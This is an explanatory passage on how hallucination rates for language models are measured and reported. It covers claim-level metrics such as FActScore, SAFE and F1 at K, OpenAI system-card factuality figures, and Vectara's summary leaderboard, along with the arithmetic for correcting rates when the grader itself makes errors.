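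5. It labels the claim as supported or not supported by what it found.

FActScore's automatic version has only the first and last steps, and it checks claims against Wikipedia.

"Not supported" is a weaker verdict than "false". For *VERISCORE*, a later method of the same kind, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked annotators to judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. Counting all 144 unsupported claims as hallucinations would give a rate of 45%, although the results contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims.

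The third step also affects the result. Min and colleagues' annotators labeled some claims irrelevant, but the published scores match the label counts only if the denominator includes those claims. The table gives each label's share, and its last column estimates the scores without the irrelevant claims.

| Model | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Published FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims |
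|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI, which searched the web, often copied claims from search results that had little to do with the person. Its error rate is about 29% if those claims count against it and about 15% if they don't.

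### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Write T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number that are supported. The usual measures are

precision = S / T

recall up to K = S / K, capped at 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FActScore is the average precision over answers in which the model doesn't abstain. One minus precision, the share of claims that are unsupported, is the long-form counterpart of the error rate over attempted answers. Precision alone favors models that say little, so LongFact's measure, F1 at K, adds recall. K is the number of supported claims at which the tester considers an answer complete. If no claim is supported, F1 at K is zero.

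Here are two answers to the same question, with K set at 64.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| Supported | 9 | 32 |
| Not supported | 1 | 8 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Recall up to 64 | 14.1% | 50% |
| F1 at 64 | 24.3% | 61.5% |

The short answer has higher precision, but the long one has a much higher F1 at 64. The F1 ranking depends on K. At K = 10 the short answer scores higher, at 90.0% to the long answer's 88.9%, but at K = 11 it falls to 85.7% while the long answer stays at 88.9%.

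As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1 at K = 2S / (T + K)

This formula has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, with claims in place of attempted answers and K in place of the number of questions, so the same break-even rule applies. Another claim raises the long answer's expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, or 31%. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. With a larger K, a model can therefore add more doubtful claims before they stop raising its expected score.

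Testers often derive K from the answers. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the tested models, which was 32 for LongFact questions, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. Under both rules, adding a few models that make many claims can raise K and lower the other models' scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the group of models shifted F1 at K by more than 10 points for identical answers. Rankings may be more stable than scores, since in *MAD-Fact* (2025) they stayed fairly stable when the recall target changed.

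A second choice is whether to average the precision of each answer or pool the claims from all answers. The two answers above have an average precision of 85%, but pooling their claims gives 82% (41 of 50). The gap can be larger in practice. Amatya and colleagues report an average precision of 35.1% for biographies by Llama 3.1 8B. The average answer has 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, so pooling gives 43.5%. Averaging gives every biography equal weight, however few claims it contains, and counts a response with no claims as zero. The error rate for the same biographies is therefore 65% with averaging and 57% with pooling.

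### Abstaining by leaving things out

When a model writes a biography, it can leave out a date it hasn't learned, and no label records the omission. A short-answer question about the same date would require it to guess or abstain, and the grader would record which.

Suppose the model behind the long answer drops its 8 most doubtful claims, of which 6 were unsupported. The answer is better, with 30 supported claims out of 32. Its error rate falls from 20% to 6%, and its F1 at 64 rises slightly, to 62.5%. If the model instead cuts the text down to the short answer, the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the reader loses 23 supported claims. The error rate alone doesn't show whether an answer lost mostly false claims or mostly true ones, so testers need to publish the number of claims and the length of the answers with it.

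Hedging has a similar effect. From "she may have studied in Vienna", one splitter might extract the claim that she studied in Vienna, while another might extract nothing. A model that hedges its doubtful statements could then get a much lower error rate with the second splitter than with the first.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words. The share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longest biographies contained almost nine times as many unsupported claims as the shortest. For descriptions of things other than people, the share rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

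They also tested whether early mistakes cause later ones. When they planted errors in the first sentence and let the model continue, precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the planted errors. Their explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short of them. If so, two models with the same knowledge can have different error rates simply because one writes longer answers by default.

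Very short answers cause a different problem, because precision then depends on how responses without claims are scored. One model that Amatya and colleagues tested had learned to reply in a word or so, and it averaged 0.1 claims per response on a set of general instructions. Its precision was 10.1% when responses without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

### How splitting moves the score

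In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the first step, splitting a text into claims. They applied seven splitting methods to the same 6,000 existing biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, and used the same checker throughout. The table shows four of the seven methods.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
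|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| PredPatt, based on grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The average score ranges from 24.1% to 35.3% across the seven methods of splitting text into claims. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, which often produced claims that were not in the biography, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". ChatGPT also overtakes GPT-4 under PredPatt. The other six methods all prompt a language model to split the text, and their averages lie within 2.3 points of one another, though their scores for GPT-4 still differ by 5 points.

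Splitting can affect F1 at K much more than it affects precision, because it changes the number of claims. GPT-4's biographies yield about 36 claims with the WiCE prompt and 78 with the researchers' own. By the scores above, about 20 and 40 of these claims are supported, so F1 at 64 for the same text would be roughly 40% with the WiCE prompt and 56% with the other. Setting K to the median claim count from the same splitter would remove much of this difference.

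Overlapping claims distort precision as well. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's method had split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Even if all four are supported, the reader learns little more from them than from one. Song and colleagues' own method extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to resolve words such as "he". Their annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

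### SAFE against human annotators

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76. VentureBeat doesn't say who decided which was right. If the sample is representative, SAFE was right on at most 93% of the claims (72% plus 76% of the other 28%) and the annotators on at most 79%. These are upper limits because both could be wrong when they agree.

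The Google DeepMind paper described such performance as "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song and colleagues also note that SAFE was tested only on FActScore's biographies, whose annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore be due to better evidence rather than better judgment.

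In a later test, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access label 786 biography claims. SAFE matched the majority label on 84.5% of them, and FActScore's automatic checker matched it on 70%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on answers to research questions, where a claim cites a paper and the checker has to decide whether the paper contains what the model attributes to it. SAFE agreed with people on 81.8% of these decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. SAFE errs partly because its searches return only short extracts from web pages, so it can miss support in a table or deep in the text.

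Such mistakes may not be evenly split between the claims a checker accepts and those it rejects. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a checker developed by Song and colleagues, using claims on which two human annotators agreed. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Unless the tester corrects for it, this pattern makes a model look less accurate than it is, most of all when real errors are rare.

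### Long-form measurement in 2025 and 2026

Newer checkers are cheaper and read more text. SAFE takes about 29 minutes and costs $0.49 per answer if it checks claims one after another. Zhao and colleagues' replacement, BAFE, looks in Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim it can't confirm there. It takes 7 minutes and costs $0.07 per answer, and it agreed with annotators on 89.3% of claims.

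Fan and colleagues changed the questions too, because LongFact had become too easy, with error rates down to about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and another model asks follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and the checker retrieves the full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the stated content. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its answers are meant to stay the same over time.

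Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard was about 30% with web search and 60% without. These figures aren't comparable to the 1% on LongFact, because HalluHard's questions are harder and a true claim with a bad citation also counts as an error.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) questioned the human labels that all these checkers rely on. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the errors. In later rounds, they reviewed the evidence for each side where an AI checker disagreed with the current label, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. On the resulting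 benchmark, the researchers' own checker was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE.

The choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of checker. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual. When they rechecked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. Changing the evidence made more difference than the training methods did.

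### Do short-answer and long-form rankings agree?

Bang and colleagues tested the same models on short questions and on questions that call for at least a paragraph, both based on Wikipedia. The three Llama 3.1 models ranked in the same order by error rate on both.

| Model | Declined, short | Error rate over attempted answers, short | Declined, long | Unsupported claims, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
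| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 13% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 9% | 43% |

The largest model's error rate is 45% lower than the smallest model's on short questions but only 21% lower in long answers. A model's abstention rate on short questions is also a poor guide to its rate on long ones. The 8B model declined most of the short questions but fewer than a quarter of the long ones. Its short-answer error rate covers only the 17% of questions it answered, which probably makes the model look more reliable than it is.

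Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared short and long answers fact by fact. They asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for 3,000 facts, first one at a time and then in requests that combined five. Nearly all the models did better when asked for one fact at a time. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was right both times or wrong both times. A model that is right 40% of the time in each format would match on about 52% of the facts by chance, so the formats measure overlapping but different things. In the combined requests, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth, though the later questions may also have been harder.

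The models that Amatya and colleagues tested were all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and their ranking depends heavily on the measure. FactGRPO and FAITH are two of the training methods they compared. F1 at 20 in the last row counts only relevant claims.

| Measure | Original model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, error rate over attempted answers | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), accuracy | 42% | 23% | 17% |
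| Biographies, precision | 35% | 34% | 37% |
| Biographies, supported claims per answer | 12.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Biographies, F1 at 20 | 33% | 34% | 4% |

FAITH comes last on both short-answer measures but first on biography precision, because it writes very little there. It is last on biographies when scored by F1 at 20. FactGRPO does much worse than the original model on TruthfulQA but slightly better on biographies by F1. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO attempted 59% of the questions and the original model only 19%. FactGRPO got more of all the questions right (5% against 3%), but a larger share of its answers were wrong, so the comparison depends on the measure. These are variants of one small model, and the differences in biography precision between these three could be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence of how leading models would rank.

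Long-form tests also sometimes rank the same models differently. In Song and colleagues' comparison of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4o came first on LongFact questions but only joint fifth on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the much smaller Mistral 7B led. If a model ranks differently on SimpleQA and LongFact, the difference may therefore come from the kind of question as much as from the length of the answer.

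## ChatGPT traffic: the share of wrong claims and the share of flawed answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain at least one major error, for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use. The share of wrong claims alone doesn't tell users how likely an answer is to mislead them. For the reasoning model o3, the two rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3, they were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

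### Three figures for each model

OpenAI gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of claims with an error of either kind, but its figure for whole responses is the share with at least one major error. The card's chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also shows the number of correct claims per response. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

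| Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| All claims per response | 7.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Wrong claims per response | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

The number of correct claims shows whether a model lowered its error rate by writing less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims per response and 70% fewer wrong ones, so most of its improvement did not come from writing less. The faster gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and 38% fewer wrong ones, a less favorable tradeoff.

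o3 and GPT-4o swap places depending on the measure. o3 got a slightly smaller share of its claims wrong, but more of its responses had a major error. It made about one more claim per response, and each additional claim is another chance to go wrong.

People who independently checked the same claims as the grader agreed with it on 75% of them, about the same as the 72% for SAFE. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The claims in this check were probably not typical of gpt-5-thinking's responses. If the grader had marked only 4.5% of them wrong, people would have had to reject at least another 20.5% that the grader accepted, but OpenAI describes the opposite pattern. The 75% therefore can't be used to calculate a margin of error for the 4.5%.

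### From wrong claims to flawed answers

Suppose that every claim has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happens to the other claims in the response. A response with n claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims (e) is 4.5% and the number of claims per answer (n) is about 7.5, so the formula gives 29% flawed answers. OpenAI reported 4.8%, about a sixth of that. For o3, the formula gives 70%, while OpenAI reported 22.0%.

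Part of the gap arises because the claim rate includes minor errors, such as a slightly wrong date, while a response counts as flawed only if it contains a major error. If errors were independent, 14% of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims and 22% of o3's would have to be major to produce the reported shares of flawed responses.

Errors also cluster within responses. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get five claims wrong in one response and none in the next ten. The table shows how large each effect would have to be to explain the figures by itself.

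| Calculation | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with any error, if errors are independent | 29% | 70% |
| Reported responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Share of errors that are major, if there is no clustering | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong claims per flawed response, if every error is major | 7.1 | 5.1 |

Clustering alone can hardly explain the gpt-5-thinking figures, because the model's flawed responses would need to average 7.1 wrong claims each, while its average response contains only 7.5 claims. A mixture of clustering and minor errors is more plausible. For example, if all the errors fell in 10% of responses, those responses would average 3.4 wrong claims each, and about half of them would need to include a major one.

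Differences in response length have a similar effect to clustering. If some responses make dozens of claims and many make none, the errors fall in fewer responses than the formula predicts from the average number of claims per response.

The card doesn't give the share of responses with at least one error, major or minor. For gpt-5-thinking, that share must be between 4.8% and 34%, since 100 responses contain about 34 wrong claims and each appears in only one response. For o3, it could be between 22% and 100%. A lawyer or editor who has to correct every error would find this share more useful than either published figure.

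### Why o3's rate depends on the test

o3's 12.7% is far below its closed-book rates, which include 33% on PersonQA. The card has results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking on several other tests. The biography and concept prompts come from FActScore and LongFact, and their rates are from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, two more charts in the card.

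| Test | Web search | What the rate counts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Biographies | Off | Wrong claims | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Biographies | On | Wrong claims | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| Concepts | Off | Wrong claims | 5.9% | 1.1% | 81% |
| Concepts | On | Wrong claims | 4.5% | 0.7% | 84% |
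| ChatGPT prompts | On | Wrong claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| ChatGPT prompts | On | Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |

SimpleQA's questions were selected for difficulty, whereas OpenAI chose the ChatGPT prompts to represent ordinary use. The models could search the web for the ChatGPT prompts but not for SimpleQA. SimpleQA also asks for one hard fact per question, while a ChatGPT response of eight or nine claims usually includes some easy ones, which lower the share of wrong claims. But that share also includes minor errors that a short question might never elicit, which raises it.

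On the long-form prompts, search alone cut o3's error rate by three quarters on biographies but by only a quarter on concepts. Search can also change how models compare. Without it, GPT-4o got 5.6% of its biography claims wrong and o3 got 24.2% wrong, but on ChatGPT prompts with search, their shares of wrong claims are almost identical. The share of wrong claims for o3 therefore means little unless the tester reports whether the model could search.

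With search on, though, both models did worse on the ChatGPT prompts than on the public long-form ones. Some of that gap may come from a difference in grading, since o3 itself extracted and checked the claims in the long-form tests.

### GPT-5 Thinking, measured again in December

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, describes the prompts and both metrics in nearly the same words as the August card. The news site Aigazine reported the values from the update's charts. "GPT-5 Thinking" is the model that the August card calls gpt-5-thinking.

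| Model and date of test | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half, to 7.3%. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, but an improved model would be unlikely to produce more flawed responses. The number of claims per response may help explain the change. A response with a major error has at least one wrong claim, so 100 responses must have contained at least 7.3 wrong claims on average. If 1.1% of claims were wrong, that requires at least 6.6 claims per response. If only about one wrong claim in seven was major, as the August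 figures suggest if errors are independent, it requires more than 40.

The December grader may therefore have split responses into many more claims, or the new prompts may have called for longer answers. The December grader may also have ignored small errors that the August grader counted. The December results, which cover both models, show a 27% improvement, whereas comparing August's 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would give 82%.

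OpenAI described the same results in two ways on the same day. The card describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch post, reports that responses with errors are 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The post gives the underlying rates only in an appendix, as shares of answers without errors, which the table converts to shares with errors.

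| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 2.7 | 31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.7 | 6% |

OpenAI states in a note that the 30% applies only with search. GPT-5.1's 8.8% equals the card's share of responses with a *major* error, so "without errors" in the post probably means without major errors.

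Press coverage made the two units easy to confuse. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, gives "hallucination rates" of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The GPT-5.1 figure matches OpenAI's share of flawed answers without search, so all three are almost certainly shares of answers. o3's rate from August is also 12.7%, but that is a share of claims, with search. A reader who compares the two figures could conclude that GPT-5.1 is no better than o3. OpenAI also published the share of responses with a major error for both models with search, which was 22.0% for o3 and 8.8% for GPT-5.1, but even that comparison is rough because the test changed.

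### Harder prompts and new baselines

In 2026, OpenAI moved from representative prompts to difficult ones and changed the comparison model several times. For GPT-5.4, it used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. Its May launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), added "high-stakes" prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI then published two cards for GPT-5.6, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and *GPT-5.6* (2026) in August, followed by the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

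| Model | Prompts | Compared with | What OpenAI counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | GPT-5.2 | Wrong claims; responses with any error | 33% lower; 18% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes; user-flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | Wrong claims | 52.5% fewer; 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | User-flagged | GPT-5.5 | Responses with any error | "slightly fewer" errors |
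| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Fact-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Wrong claims; responses with any error | roughly 60% lower on all three |
| GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Responses with any error | "substantially fewer" errors |

"Major" has disappeared from the response measure, which makes it stricter. The meaning of "hallucination rate" has shifted as well. In August 2025 it was a share of claims, while the July and September 2026 cards define a "response-level hallucination rate" and describe no claim rate for the user-flagged conversations. (They also report whether a model repeats the particular error that the user flagged.)

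GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in July, and roughly 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for everyday chats, in August. Between the two results, OpenAI updated Sol, changed the baseline and added two prompt sets, so comparing them doesn't show how much Sol itself improved.

OpenAI warns in all three cards that the prompts are unusually likely to cause hallucinations and that the rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing prompts this way can also favor the newer model. Suppose two models each make errors on 10 of 100 prompts, but only 6 of those prompts are the same. If a tester uses only the 10 prompts on which the older model failed, the newer one will fail on 6, so its error rate will appear 40% lower even though the two models are equally reliable. The cards say that the flagged conversations come from "prior models", which may or may not include the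 baseline. For the August version of Sol, the reduction was about as large on the other two prompt sets, so this kind of selection probably doesn't explain most of the reduction.

### Reductions without a base rate

The 52.5% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant comes without either model's rate of wrong claims. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, which is 105 fewer wrong claims per 1,000, or from 2% to 0.95%, which is about 10 fewer. A user deciding whether to check a medical answer needs to know the actual rate.

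"Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a smaller share of claims are wrong or that there are fewer wrong claims, and OpenAI says in the same post that the new model's answers are shorter. Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 10 claims per answer, of which 2 were wrong, and GPT-5.5 Instant averages 7, of which 0.95 are wrong. The number of wrong claims per answer has fallen by 52.5%, but the error rate has fallen by 32%, from 20% to 13.6%. The number of correct claims per response, a measure OpenAI published in August 2025, would settle the question.

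Such reductions can be combined across releases only if the prompts, grader and search settings stayed the same. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations on high-stakes questions by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it. Combining the 26.8% with the later 52.5% reduction would leave 35% of the original rate (73.2% × 47.5%), a total reduction of 65% over two releases, but OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the 52.5% was measured with web access.

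A reduction in wrong claims doesn't show how much the share of flawed answers fell. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. An answer with two errors is still flawed if a new model corrects only one of them. If errors were independent and both models made the same number of claims, these percentages would imply about 1.5 wrong claims per response for GPT-5.2 and 1.0 for GPT-5.4, with errors in roughly 79% and 65% of responses. If errors cluster in some responses, the true rates could be quite different.

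In August 2025, the share of flawed answers was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the share of wrong claims was 65% lower. A little of this gap arises because gpt-5-thinking made fewer claims. To explain the rest, a smaller proportion of its errors must have been major, or its major errors must have been concentrated in fewer answers.

### Three figures for GPT-6 Astra in two days

OpenAI published absolute rates when it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, but changed them twice. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post.

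| Version of the post | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copies, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 | 66% |
| Later copy, September 3 | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 | 79% |
| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 | 66% |

Astra's relative improvement looks larger in the middle version, even though the gap in points is smaller. Subtracting a few points from both models' rates raises the percentage reduction when the rates are this low.

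OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, set-up and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their earlier values. That looks more like a change in the test or the grading than random variation in one model's answers.

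Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. If the rates are shares of answers and the two runs were independent, a drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be due to chance with fewer than about 500 items, but not with several thousand.

Forlini doesn't say whether Astra's 4.2% is a share of answers or of claims. If it is a share of answers, Astra did better than GPT-5.2, which had major errors in 5.8% of its responses to ordinary prompts. If it is a share of claims, it is about five times GPT-5.2's 0.8%, though that may be only because Astra's prompts were harder.

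## Vectara's summary leaderboard: how grader errors distort low rates

When a model makes few errors, the grader's mistakes can account for most of its published hallucination rate. Vectara's leaderboard is a useful example because some of its rates are below 1%. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source text doesn't support. The model is given the text, so the test measures faithfulness to a document rather than recall.

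### A score and a cut-off

Each model is given an article and told to summarize it using only the information in the article. A classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), trained to compare a summary with its source, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with five invented details counts no more than a summary with one.

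Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately through an "answer rate". The hallucination rate is therefore an error rate over attempted answers, and a model can lower it by declining difficult articles. The older version of the test guarded against this by using the same documents for every model. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, last updated in August 2025, reports that every rate came from the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that all the models had summarized. The version launched that November scores each model on whichever articles it summarized. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but declines 5, including 3 of those 10. Its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 7.4% (7 / 95), and its answer rate of 95% is still high enough for it to be included in Vectara's launch charts.

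The tester also has to recognize refusals. The older version of the leaderboard treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Vectara and three universities. The new prompt tells a model that can't summarize a text to reply "I am unable to summarize this text". That reply has seven words, so the old rule would count it as a summary, and Vectara has presumably replaced the rule.

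### Longer documents, higher rates

The older test used short texts, mostly news articles, with a median length of about 217 words. By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores near the top, so Vectara assembled more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a technical manual on how a processor starts up. The company also rewrote the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the original's length.

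| Model | Older test, August 2025 | New test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (lowest) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed | 13.6% |

No single multiplier converts old rates into new ones. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed, while gpt-oss-120b's at least quadrupled. The two models were about 4 summaries apart out of 831 on the older test, which could easily be due to chance, but the gap on the new test is far too large to be explained that way.

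Vectara notes that several of the models with rates above 10% are reasoning models. The older results include some closer comparisons, but these are mixed.

| Less reasoning | Rate | More reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 8.0% | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% |
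| o4-mini, low | 6.8% | o4-mini, high | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 4.9% | GPT-5, high | 1.4% |

The last three rows each compare one model at two reasoning settings, and more reasoning didn't clearly raise the rate in any of them. Reasoning might do more harm on long documents, but a list of reasoning models with high rates isn't enough evidence of that without the same models' rates at lower settings.

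### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Write t for the true share of summaries that contain a hallucination, s for the share of those that the grader catches, and f for the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags. The observed rate is

o = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a grader flags 90% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the true hallucination rate is 2%, 1,000 summaries include 20 hallucinated ones and 980 sound ones. The grader flags 18 of the hallucinated summaries and 49 of the sound ones, so the observed rate is 6.7%.

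| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged summaries that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 8% |

If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls by only 13%. Halving the true rate from 40% to 20% lowers the observed rate by 44%. False alarms set a floor under the observed rate, much as faulty reference answers do on SimpleQA. Above a true rate of 33%, this grader's misses outnumber its false alarms, so the observed rate is too low.

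The 5% is only an illustration, and HHEM's false-alarm rate must have been lower on the older test. HHEM flagged 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries there, or about 6 out of 831. Even if all 6 were false alarms, HHEM wrongly flagged less than 1% of the model's sound summaries. Missed hallucinations may be the bigger problem at such low rates. If HHEM caught only half of the hallucinations and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 1.4%.

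### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for t gives

t = (o − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. In the example, the correction gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%, the true rate.

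The result is very sensitive to f. If the tester believes that the grader wrongly flags 4% of sound summaries, the corrected rate is 3.1%, and at 6% it is 0.8%. Estimating f and s takes a sample of responses that both people and the grader have labeled. For n graded summaries, and a labeled sample with m₁ sound summaries and m₂ hallucinated ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

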